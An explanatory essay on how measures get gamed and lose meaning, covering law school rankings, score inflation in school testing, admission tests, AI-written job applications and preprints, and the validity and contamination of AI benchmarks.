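In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had ranked first every year, stopped giving data to U.S. News. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (Gerken, 2022), the school's dean, Heather Gerken, complained that median test scores and grades made up 20% of a school's rank. She wrote that this pressed schools to pass over promising applicants who could not afford test preparation, and sent millions of dollars in scholarships to high scorers instead of the neediest students. By her account, only Harvard and Yale still gave aid based entirely on need. She also objected that the ranking in effect counted graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed.

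Most of the other leading schools followed. By January 2023, only Chicago and Cornell among the top 14 still planned to take part, according to ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts*. The others could withhold data but not leave the list, because U.S. News kept ranking them using figures the American Bar Association collects. U.S. News also dropped several statistics the association did not collect, such as spending per student, and changed the weights. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) describes these changes.

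| What the ranking counts | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates' outcomes, mainly jobs and the bar exam | 26% | 58% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity, including LSAT scores | 21% | 10% |
| Resources, such as staff per student | 13% | 7% |

Such a change can reverse the order of two schools even when nothing has happened at either. In an invented example, School A scores 80 out of 100 for outcomes and 60 for reputation, School B scores 60 for outcomes and 80 for reputation, and they are equal in everything else. B leads by 2.8 points under the old weights, and A leads by 6.6 under the new ones.

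The real list moved in much the same way. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The US News T14 Is Dead* (2026) reports that the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places from 1990 to 2022, with three tiny exceptions, and that this group then broke up. Texas A&M had been climbing steadily, but it jumped from 46th to 29th in the year the formula changed and has since reached 22nd. In 2026 Stanford took first place alone. Lat's *Stanford Ends Yale's Reign As The #1 Law School* (2026) attributes this partly to jobs. Of Stanford's graduates, 98.4% counted as employed or in further study, compared with 96.2% of Yale's, a gap of about five people in a class the size of Yale's.

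The new formula is probably an improvement, because jobs and bar results are closer to an outside criterion than a survey of strangers, but they are still open to pressure. TaxProf Blog (2026) quotes the current rules, which give full credit for long-term, full-time fellowships funded by the school if the role requires bar passage or a law degree. This answers Gerken's complaint, and she says Yale's fellowships are highly selective and pay as well as outside ones. But it lets a school with enough money raise its employment figure by funding fellowships for its own graduates. BARBRI's *The Rankings Have Changed. Is Your Bar Prep Strategy Ready?* (2026), a sales page from a bar-exam course company, tells schools that bar passage is now 25% of their rank.

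Other rankings went through similar upsets in 2026. MIT ended Princeton's 15 years as the top national university when U.S. News added graduates' earnings by major, as The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026) reports. Several of the top-ranked high schools in western New York fell thousands of places because the state did not let U.S. News have their Advanced Placement exam results, according to Wooten (2026), in *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings*. Colleges still promote their rankings. Moody (2026), in *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes*, describes a wave of press releases celebrating that year's results, some from colleges that had slipped.

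### Raising a score without teaching the subject

Public schools face a simpler formula, usually based on how well their pupils do on a state test. Suppose a math test covers the same 40 of the curriculum's 100 topics every year, and pupils know about half of each topic. They would score about 50%.

A teacher can raise the score by giving extra lessons or better explanations. If pupils then know 60% of the math instead of 50%, the score and their knowledge both rise by ten points.

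The teacher can also move time from untested topics to tested ones. If pupils then know 70% of the tested material and 40% of the rest, the score rises to 70%, but their knowledge of the whole subject rises only from 50% to 52%. If their knowledge of the untested topics fell to 35%, they would know less math than before and still score 70%. Something like this happened with early tests that covered only basic skills. Teachers did not spend time on more demanding thinking, according to *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* in Issues in Science and Technology.

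Coaching pupils on the test's format raises their math scores without teaching them math. They learn how to eliminate wrong options, or that a certain phrase always calls for subtraction. Cheating also raises scores, and pupils learn nothing from it. In 2003 Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's records for classrooms where scores shot up one year and fell back the next, and where pupils shared improbable runs of identical answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

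When scores rise on one test, scores on a different test of the same subject should rise by a similar amount only if schools have taught more. Researchers use the term score inflation for scores that rise more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, and they look for it by giving pupils a test they haven't been prepared for.

### Giving pupils a different test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban district that took part on condition of anonymity. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test, which the paper calls Test C, until 1986, and a similar one, Test B, from 1987. It published each school's results, and people there saw the stakes as high. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test, Test C, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

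The scores are grade equivalents, so 3.7 means the typical performance of a child seven months into third grade. In math, the median school scored 4.25 on Test C in 1986, dropped to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, and climbed back to about 4.3 by 1990. Although the published scores had recovered, the median school now scored only about 3.8 on Test C, some four months lower than in 1986. Teachers seem to have stopped preparing students for Test C and started preparing them for Test B.

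About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990, which allows a more direct comparison.

| Subject | National percentile on Test B (counted) | National percentile on Test C (did not count) |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 67 | 51 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 |

The gap in math was equal to seven months of schooling. Another group took a new test that the researchers had written to cover the same content as Test B using different kinds of questions, some open-ended. After using results from two other districts to adjust for the new test's difficulty, the researchers found that these pupils also did seven months worse in math, and three months worse in reading.

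Children might do worse on a test that doesn't count because they don't try as hard. Koretz and colleagues tested for this by giving some pupils a second version of Test B, with different questions of the same type, a few weeks after the real one. The results differed by no more than a month, or two percentile points, so lack of effort can hardly explain a gap of seven months. Changes in the district's population could not explain the decline either. But the study covers only one grade in one unnamed district, and its results for reading were mixed.

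In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Richard Phelps calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and blames lax security instead. The cheating in Chicago showed that security matters. But if pupils in the 1991 study had mainly been learning leaked answers, they should have done much worse on the second version of Test B, which had different questions. They seem to have learned something that carried over to any test of that type but not to other types.

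In a larger case, results on Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, could earn teachers bonuses or bring outside intervention in their schools (Education Week, 1998). By late 1997 scores had risen in every subject at every level of schooling, according to White's *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (1997). RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared these gains with Kentucky's results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils, with no consequences for their schools. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' math scores rose by about 0.6 of a standard deviation on the state test and by less than 0.2 on the national one. The gap was about as large for eighth-graders.

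So some of the gain was probably real, though much smaller than it looked. Kentucky's fourth-grade reading average on the national test later rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Lauress Wise noticed that the share of pupils left out of the test because of disabilities or limited English had risen from 3.9% to 8.9% over the same period, which could have raised the average by itself. Wise used the excluded pupils' results on the state's own test to estimate how they would have done on the national one. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that there was still a gain after this adjustment.

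### Accountability that raised achievement

Pupils may have learned more even where scores were inflated, and later studies looked for gains on tests without stakes. No Child Left Behind, a federal law of 2002, required every state to test pupils regularly and penalize schools that fell short. Some states already had such systems, so the law changed much less for them. In 2011 Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared those states with the ones that had no such system before the law. They found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-graders' math scores on the national assessment by about 0.23 of a standard deviation, but they found no gain in fourth-grade reading.

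The argument over Texas was more heated. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes two conflicting RAND reports. One, from 2000, praised the state's progress on the national assessment. The other, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found only small gains on that assessment, much like the rest of the country's, while scores on the state's own test soared.

David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues later avoided the dispute over tests by following Texas pupils into adulthood. They reported in 2016 that when a high school was at risk of the lowest rating, its pupils did better on the state test, were more likely to finish a four-year degree, and earned slightly more at 25. Pressure to win a higher rating had no such benefit overall. Some schools seeking one classified low-scoring pupils as having special needs, which kept their scores out of the rating, and low scorers at these schools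 ended up with less education and lower earnings. Whether the test helped or harmed pupils therefore depended on whether their school could improve its rating more easily by teaching them or by excluding their scores.

### Why universities brought back admission tests

Hundreds of American universities stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the two main college admission tests, when the pandemic closed test centers in 2020. Critics of the tests had wanted this for years, partly because richer applicants score higher and can pay for coaching. MIT restored its requirement in 2022, saying that without scores it could not reliably predict who would cope with its courses, especially in math. Dartmouth, Yale, Brown, Harvard and the University of Texas at Austin announced in 2024 that they would do the same. Princeton followed in October 2025, starting with the 2027–28 admissions cycle.

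Several of these decisions relied on new data. In 2024 John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine studied students at a group of very selective private universities. Among students of the same sex, race and family background, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year grades about 0.43 of a point higher, on a four-point scale, than those with 1200. The difference in first-year grades between students with high-school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 of a point. At Austin, where scores had been optional, students who submitted them had first-semester grades 0.86 of a point higher on average than those who did not, after adjusting for factors such as class rank.

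College grades are an imperfect criterion because they come largely from exams, as did the school grades that psychologists used to validate intelligence tests. The comparison between test scores and high-school grades also depends on who is in the sample. Nearly everyone at these universities had excellent high-school grades, so those grades could not distinguish them, just as the consulting firm's interview ratings did little to distinguish its ten recruits. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark studied a much broader group, tens of thousands of graduates of Chicago's public schools, and found in 2020 that high-school grades predicted who would finish college far better than ACT scores did. A university with a wide range of applicants might therefore reasonably rely on grades, even though MIT has good reason to want the test.

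Coaching raises SAT scores less than critics feared. In a 2009 review of the research, Derek Briggs estimated the average gain at roughly 30 points, which is small compared with the 400-point gap in the study of selective universities. Optional testing also had drawbacks. Dartmouth's researchers found that many applicants from poorer backgrounds had withheld scores of around 1400 because these were below the college's usual range. Its admissions officers compare each score with those of other pupils at the same school, so a 1400 from a school where few came near it would have helped the applicant.

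Teachers have also been under pressure to raise high-school grades, because pupils need them. The University of California stopped considering test scores altogether, although its own faculty task force had reported in 2020 that scores predicted college performance better than high-school grades did. In November 2025, a working group at its San Diego campus reported that the number of new students whose math was below high-school level had grown nearly thirtyfold in five years, and that they now made up about one in eight new students. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the most basic remedial course had a perfect average in high-school math. The group blamed lost schooling during the pandemic as well as grade inflation and the end of testing, so its figures cannot show how many of these students a test would have identified.

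## What do fluent speech and writing tell us about ability?

A university that doubts its applicants' grades and test scores can still read their essays or talk to them. Outside schools, people mostly judge one another's intelligence from speech and writing, without scores. Fluency is evidence of ability, but its strength depends on which features the judge notices and how hard those features are to produce.

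### How well do people judge intelligence?

Even people who know someone well judge that person's intelligence only a little better than chance. *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence* (Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković, 2020) cites an earlier study in which measured IQ correlated 0.29 with acquaintances' ratings and 0.32 with people's ratings of themselves. At a correlation of 0.3, someone judging which of two people is brighter would agree with the test about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If IQ is a fair measure of ability, differences in ability account for only about 9% of the variation in ratings.

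An IQ score is imperfect, and an acquaintance may have seen abilities that the test misses. But in the same study, self-ratings correlated 0.52 with acquaintances' ratings, so the raters agreed with each other more than with the test. When Bratko and colleagues asked Croatian twins to estimate their parents' intelligence, the two twins' estimates correlated 0.60 on average. The twins also rated their fathers as more intelligent than their mothers, although research on measured intelligence has found no consistent difference between the sexes. People can evidently share an inaccurate impression of someone's intelligence.

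People can tell very little about intelligence from a face. Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, gave IQ tests to 80 biology students in Prague, photographed them, and had 85 strangers rate how intelligent they looked. The average ratings were related to IQ for the men but not for the women. Average ratings are more accurate than individual ones because the judges' errors partly cancel out. After allowing for attractiveness, a single judge's ratings of the men typically had a correlation of only 0.06 with IQ. The average ratings were much more closely related to attractiveness, with a correlation of 0.50 for men and 0.90 for women, though attractiveness was unrelated to IQ. Judges also thought that long faces with large noses and pointed chins looked clever, but face shape was unrelated to IQ.

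Talamas, Mavor and Perrett (2016), in *Blinded by Beauty*, found that attractiveness distracted strangers who judged photographs of 100 students at the University of St Andrews. The strangers' ratings predicted the students' grades better once the researchers controlled for attractiveness. Ratings of how conscientious a student looked also predicted grades better than ratings of how intelligent the student looked.

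Strangers judge intelligence better when they can hear a person speak. Kleisner and colleagues cite a study in which strangers rated people they watched on film. Their ratings correlated 0.38 with measured intelligence when the sound was on, but did not correlate significantly when it was off. In other research, ratings of how fluently people spoke correlated 0.53 with measured intelligence, which would let a judge pick the brighter of two people about 68% of the time. A firm that listens to how candidates talk is therefore using real evidence of their intelligence.

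First impressions can predict other outcomes about as well. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* cites a meta-analysis in which strangers' judgments from brief observations had an average correlation of 0.39 with outcomes such as supervisors' evaluations and teachers' effectiveness. But a supervisor may reward the same manner that impressed the strangers, so this is weaker evidence of ability than it looks.

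Some people judge intelligence more accurately than others. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which Christoph Heine and colleagues showed 198 people in Germany 50 one-minute videos of speakers doing things like reading out a weather report or explaining the word "symmetry". The most accurate judges relied on how clearly the speakers articulated, their vocabulary, and what they said. These judges also tended to be more intelligent. Most participants were students, and many studied psychology, so recruiters might do better or worse. If the result holds in hiring, the consulting firm's loop could run in either direction, because able interviewers would be better at recognizing able candidates than interviewers hired mainly for their polish.

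Listeners' judgments of a speaker also depend on audio quality, even when it reflects the videoconferencing microphone rather than the person, as Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025) found in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*. A cheap microphone could hurt a candidate's chances in an online interview, and superficial fluency may likewise sway the people whose ratings developers use to train AI models.

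### Speaking time and leadership

Groups often reward people for how much they talk. Psychologists use the term "babble hypothesis" for the idea that only the amount matters. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that members of small groups who spoke for longer were more likely to emerge as leaders, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality and gender. The members were university students working on a task, according to the World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021).

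So if two members were equally intelligent, the group was more likely to see the more talkative one as a leader. Intelligence could still have mattered, because intelligent people may talk more and gain influence that way. The World Economic Forum goes further and tells readers that it hardly matters what they say. MacLaren is more careful in PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), where he allows that speaking time may matter only because it goes with other behavior, such as posture or tone of voice, and that his team may not have found the best way to measure what people said.

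*Signaling with babble?*, by Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues, found a similar result with a different task. In the study, 198 students in 38 teams worked together over Zoom on a simulated climb of Mount Everest. *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an article from Louisiana State University, explains that each member had information the others lacked, such as a weather forecast, so everyone had a reason to speak. The researchers assigned the roles at random and measured speaking time from the recordings. Members who talked more were again more likely to emerge as leaders, and their teammates could tell who had talked most. The LSU article adds that researchers have not settled what speaking time indicates. It is associated with measures of intelligence, but it may be a better sign of dominance.

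Speaking time may also reflect status that a group has already granted. People let someone they defer to speak more often and interrupt that person less, so influence can lead to more speaking time as well as result from it. Assigning roles at random prevents job titles from having this effect, but students still differ in confidence, reputation and gender. *Who Gets the Floor?* reports that women spoke less than men and that this difference helped explain why men were more likely to become leaders. In MacLaren's groups, men received about one more vote than women on average, while Loignon and colleagues found that gender made little difference once they accounted for speaking time.

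A group that picks its most talkative member as leader may therefore be confirming a rank that people held before anyone spoke. That member may still be a good leader. Both experiments measured whom people saw as a leader, not who would have led best.

### Why a costly letter can be informative

A display of ability is safer to rely on if producing it takes people without the ability more effort than it is worth to them. The economist Michael Spence built a model of hiring on this idea in 1973. Suppose a cover letter tailored to the job gives any applicant an advantage worth two hours of effort. An able applicant, who quickly grasps what the job requires, can write one in an hour, while anyone else needs three. Writing the letter leaves the able applicant an hour ahead but would leave anyone else an hour behind, so only able applicants write it.

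A tailored letter is informative because the reward is worth the effort of writing one for able applicants but not for the others. This is true even if the letter is of no use to the employer and contains no evidence of skill. If half the applicants are able, reading a tailored letter raises the employer's estimate that its writer is able from 50% to 100%.

If AI lets everybody write the letter in five minutes, everybody will, and an employer who reads one is back to a 50% chance that the applicant is able. The signal can also fail long before everybody can write the letter equally fast. If able applicants needed 30 minutes and the others 90, the others would still take three times as long, but they would write it anyway because the reward is worth two hours of work.

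Able applicants might respond by writing something more impressive. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that this can leave people worse off than they were without AI, even if employers can still tell who is able. Suppose, for example, that better letters take proportionally longer to write, and that an able applicant has to write one so good that weaker applicants would need two hours to match it. If weaker applicants take three times as long to write any given letter, the able applicant needs 40 minutes. If AI speeds everyone up but helps weaker applicants most, so that they take only one and a half times as long, the able applicant needs 80 minutes, twice as long as before, even though AI has made writing faster.

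AI does not necessarily make letters less informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) also use a model, and find that giving applicants AI can either increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes. It might reduce them if able applicants benefited more from the tool, for example because they could spot its errors and weaker applicants could not. Which effect is larger depends on the tool and the applicants, and has to be determined from data.

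### What happened when tailored letters became cheap

Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website, provided a test. Freelancers apply with a price and a brief proposal, which serves as a cover letter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, the platform gave many of its paying members a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

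Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, based mostly on whether the freelancer had engaged with the particular job, and marked down proposals copied from the freelancer's earlier ones. They also found that before ChatGPT, freelancers applied an average of about a minute and a half after opening the job post. Even a display that takes fairly little effort can therefore serve as a signal when most applicants don't bother with it.

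In that period the proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Freelancers got higher scores on the proposals they spent longer on. Those who had spent longer were also more likely, if hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were willing to pay more for tailoring, but showed no clear sign of being willing to pay more for good English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills.

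| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for tailoring, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star finish for each three extra points | 5 percentage points | None |

Galdin and Silbert estimate that the premium employers paid for tailored proposals fell by about 40%, although their abstract implies that employers stopped paying it altogether. Proposal scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer indicated that the freelancer would do the job well.

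Freelancers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to finish with five stars, but employers could no longer see that effort in the text. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that freelancers spent longer on scored lower, perhaps because their edits replaced wording that closely matched the job post.

Tailoring was a weak signal even before ChatGPT, when scores for how well proposals were tailored explained only about 1% of the variation in which hired freelancers finished with five stars. This figure probably understates how informative the proposals were across all applicants, because hired freelancers, like the consulting firm's ten recruits, are a selected group.

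Galdin and Silbert then modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and removed the written signal. In the model, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognize ability, and more able freelancers could not easily compete by cutting their prices because they tended to need higher pay. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers lost very little, because lower wages roughly made up for less able workers.

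These percentages depend on how the model measures ability. It infers each freelancer's ability from their asking price and the effort they put into the proposal, which assumes that more able people find proposals easier to write. The link between effort and five-star ratings partly supports this assumption, but nobody tested the freelancers' skills separately. The simulation also removes the signal completely, while real employers still gave it some weight in 2024. The results are best read as an estimate of what employers could lose.

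Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same platform over eight months in 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.3 standard deviations, and access to it helped applicants who had previously written generic letters the most. In the latest version of the paper, from November 2026, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52% after the tool arrived, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

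The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened even for people who wrote their own letters, by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Employers could apparently recognize some AI letters, but not reliably enough to keep trusting the rest. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than newcomers did.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs freelancers completed, or how much freelancers charged. This result is compatible with the simulation, which predicts a large change in who gets the work but only a small drop in how many jobs employers fill. Employers also had other information to use, and AI may have helped weaker freelancers finish jobs they would once have failed.

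Help with writing does not always make hiring worse. Cui and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton on a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar. The tool helped job seekers get hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. If clean prose had been an important signal of ability, employers should have been disappointed in some of the people they hired. Perhaps the tool only made applicants' real skills easier to see. This fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers paid for evidence of attention to the job rather than for good English.

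Two field experiments from Tilburg University also suggest that it matters which part of a letter improves. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved applicants' cover letters, especially the weaker ones, but the applicants didn't get more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Able writers therefore have a reason not to use AI, but only if recruiters can tell that a letter was written without it.

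### Complex prose in scientific papers

Scientists also use writing as a rough guide to quality, since an author who can explain a difficult result precisely has probably thought about it carefully. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether this still works. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large repositories, covering January 2018 to June 2024.

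To identify papers written with AI, the researchers compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before ChatGPT and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

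Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to have been published, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely. The AI-assisted papers also had more complex prose on average, so a reader who still took complexity as a good sign would have favored the wrong ones.

Publication is a doubtful proxy, particularly over such a short period, because a sound paper posted in spring 2024 might still have been under review that June. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, using reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and found the same reversal.

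That check makes the pattern more convincing but doesn't explain it. Kusumegi and colleagues believe that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. Reviewers may also have recognized the style and marked papers down for it, including some good ones. Or the most complex AI-assisted papers may have been the ones their authors edited least. Complexity would then be a sign of carelessness, much as the highest-scoring AI proposals on Freelancer.com were often the ones people had spent the least time on.

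The method for detecting AI uses only the abstract and probably misses authors who heavily revise what a model gives them. Some of the most careful users of AI may therefore be in the "human" group, which would make AI-assisted papers look worse than they are. Authors were also not randomly assigned to use AI, so the study cannot show that AI caused the reversal. The data predate more capable models.

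Losing fluent prose as a signal also has benefits, because fluency was always partly a test of whether English was the author's first language. After scientists began to use AI, they produced about 36 to 60% more papers, depending on the repository, and the increase was largest for researchers with Asian names. If everyone's prose is equally polished, the standard could move towards ability, as in the model of the drifting standard, but only if judges can also see some evidence of ability. A busy editor who relied on the prose may have nothing else to judge by until somebody checks the methods.

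### What judges turn to instead

Live conversation and live tests are the obvious replacements, and in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends them for more valuable jobs. But they take too long for small jobs. An employer on Freelancer.com may receive about 60 applications within minutes, and spending half an hour with each applicant would take 30 hours, for a job that might pay $100. The employer could talk only to the most promising few, but would first need a way to choose them. Conversation also lets looks, microphone quality and confident talk sway employers again, so a test with a fixed task and scoring scheme is safer.

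Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This is close to an outside criterion, because the employer sees the work itself. On a $110 job, trying out five freelancers would cost $55, and the employer would probably use only one person's work. If freelancers do the trial at home, the results may also reflect what AI can do. This matters if the employer needs someone who can work without AI, but not if the freelancers will use the same tools on the job.

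Supervision makes a trial harder to fake, but a firm can supervise only a limited number of hours. In the example of the tailored letter, a trial that required more than two hours of effort from weaker applicants would be enough to keep them out. If the firm could offer only a shorter trial, able applicants would have to supply the rest of the proof in writing. In Vaccari's model, longer trials can also leave employers knowing less. A company with a monopoly on AI assistance might respond to them by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of able ones, and employers could then no longer tell the two groups apart. No one has shown that AI companies behave this way, and in the same model employers learn everyone's ability when several companies sell the same tool.

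Reputation is much easier for the employer to check. Cui and colleagues report that as tailoring lost its influence on Freelancer.com, the link between callbacks and reputation scores, which summarize a freelancer's past work and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, but they infer ability from the proposals using a model. In their data, freelancers with better reputations were more likely to finish with five stars, both before and after AI.

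This change hurts newcomers. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, about a fifth of applications came from freelancers who had never been hired on the platform, up from an eighth before ChatGPT. A tailored proposal had been one of the few ways they could stand out. Without it, employers are more likely to choose freelancers who have been hired before, who then collect more reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that the problem could be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have less of a record to show.

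Science has a similar shortcut in pedigree, meaning where an author trained or works. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors who can no longer trust the prose will rely more on pedigree, which would undo some of what AI has done for outsiders. They suggest that AI reviewers could check claims and methods instead, but they don't know whether this would direct attention to a paper's substance or create new problems. An editor can check pedigree in a few seconds, but relying on it repeats the mistakes of whoever admitted or hired the author, including any made because a fluent essay or a confident interview impressed them.

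## How does an AI benchmark come to define the ability it was built to test?

Charm can't affect the score on a fixed task with a written scoring rule, and AI researchers have relied on such tests for decades. In 1987, a US defense agency's first benchmark for transcribing speech showed that the most advanced AI systems did no better than simple statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this result helped cause a slump in interest and funding that lasted until 2012, when a neural network won easily on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of the field, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best previous score on a relevant benchmark.

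Influential benchmarks tend to go through the same stages. Researchers name a set of tasks after an ability, and developers use the scores to guide training and choose between models. Then the benchmark reaches saturation, meaning the best models all do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them, and a harder benchmark replaces it.

### From word problems to "reasoning"

GSM8K, a benchmark from 2021, is a set of grade-school math word problems. In a typical problem, a baker might sell 12 boxes of rolls in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at $4 a box, and the model has to work out how much money she takes in. The model gets the point if its final number exactly matches the right answer, 72. To do that, it has to follow the story, choose the right operations, do the arithmetic and present the number in the expected form.

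Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and consider it a generally valid test of grade-school math, but they list what it measures as "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Its creators called it useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Both descriptions are broader than grade-school math, though the questions have not changed. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve grade-school word problems. It is weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning, which also includes finding proofs and noticing that a problem has no solution, and weaker still about reasoning in general.

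Twenty-nine specialists on the team reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 to see how well researchers support such names. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a definition that specialists widely accept. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity.

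Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

A benchmark's tasks can also fail to measure the ability it is named for. If researchers borrow questions from an exam that bans calculators, the numbers will make the arithmetic easy, and the results won't predict how well a model handles harder numbers. In the review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks, which can carry over their faults. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, and they did not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential.

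*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) argues more broadly that a finite set of particular tasks cannot represent a general ability such as "language understanding", and that researchers nevertheless let benchmarks like ImageNet define which tasks matter. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper's warning about definitions is fair, but every exam is finite, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how a limited test can support a broader claim if enough other evidence fits it. For many benchmarks, nobody has collected that evidence.

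### Training and choosing models by the score

A benchmark's name matters more once money and decisions depend on the score. Technology executives tell shareholders how their models scored on MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs in which benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. An engineering director who reads that a model scored 70% on a coding benchmark may reorganize a team around the model without looking at any of the benchmark's tasks.

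Engineers at an AI developer try many changes to a model and its training data and keep those that raise the scores. As *Benchmarking Culture* puts it, "once you declare your expectations and metrics, everything becomes optimization." Bean and colleagues point out that this process can tailor a whole field's methods to one popular test, even if no model sees a question in advance. The methods that remain were all selected by their scores on that test, much as the consulting firm's recruits were all selected by the same interview.

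Just as the consulting firm's recruits later became interviewers, language models now help write and grade benchmarks. In the review, 31.2% of benchmarks included items written by language models, and 17.1% used a model to grade at least some answers. Models that did well on earlier benchmarks are therefore helping to set the standard for later ones, although people still choose which models to use and which results to believe.

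### Seeing the questions and practicing the type

A model's score can rise because it was trained on the benchmark's own questions or on similar ones. The first is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers gather training text from all over the internet, where many benchmarks are posted. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls the second "training on the test task". The term covers practices such as adding exam-style questions to the training data or choosing the data by their effect on benchmark results. The paper does not consider these practices wrongdoing.

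Suppose a model can solve 60% of coding tasks it has never seen. If a fifth of a benchmark's tasks were in its training data, and it solves 95% of those, it will score 67%. The extra seven points should disappear on new tasks of the same kind. Gains from practicing that kind of task should remain on the new tasks, but may disappear on a different sort of test.

| What changed in training | Score on the original questions | Score on new questions of the same type | Score on a different test of the same ability |
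|---|---|---|---|
| The data included the benchmark's questions | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| The data included similar tasks | Rises | Rises | Rises only if the practice taught something broader |
| The model's general ability improved | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The American third-graders whose math preparation carried over only to tests of the same type fitted the middle row.

A developer can look for contamination by comparing the training data with the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 benchmark items, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research showing that a search for identical text misses paraphrased questions, and that test material can enter training data indirectly through data sets derived from the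 benchmark.

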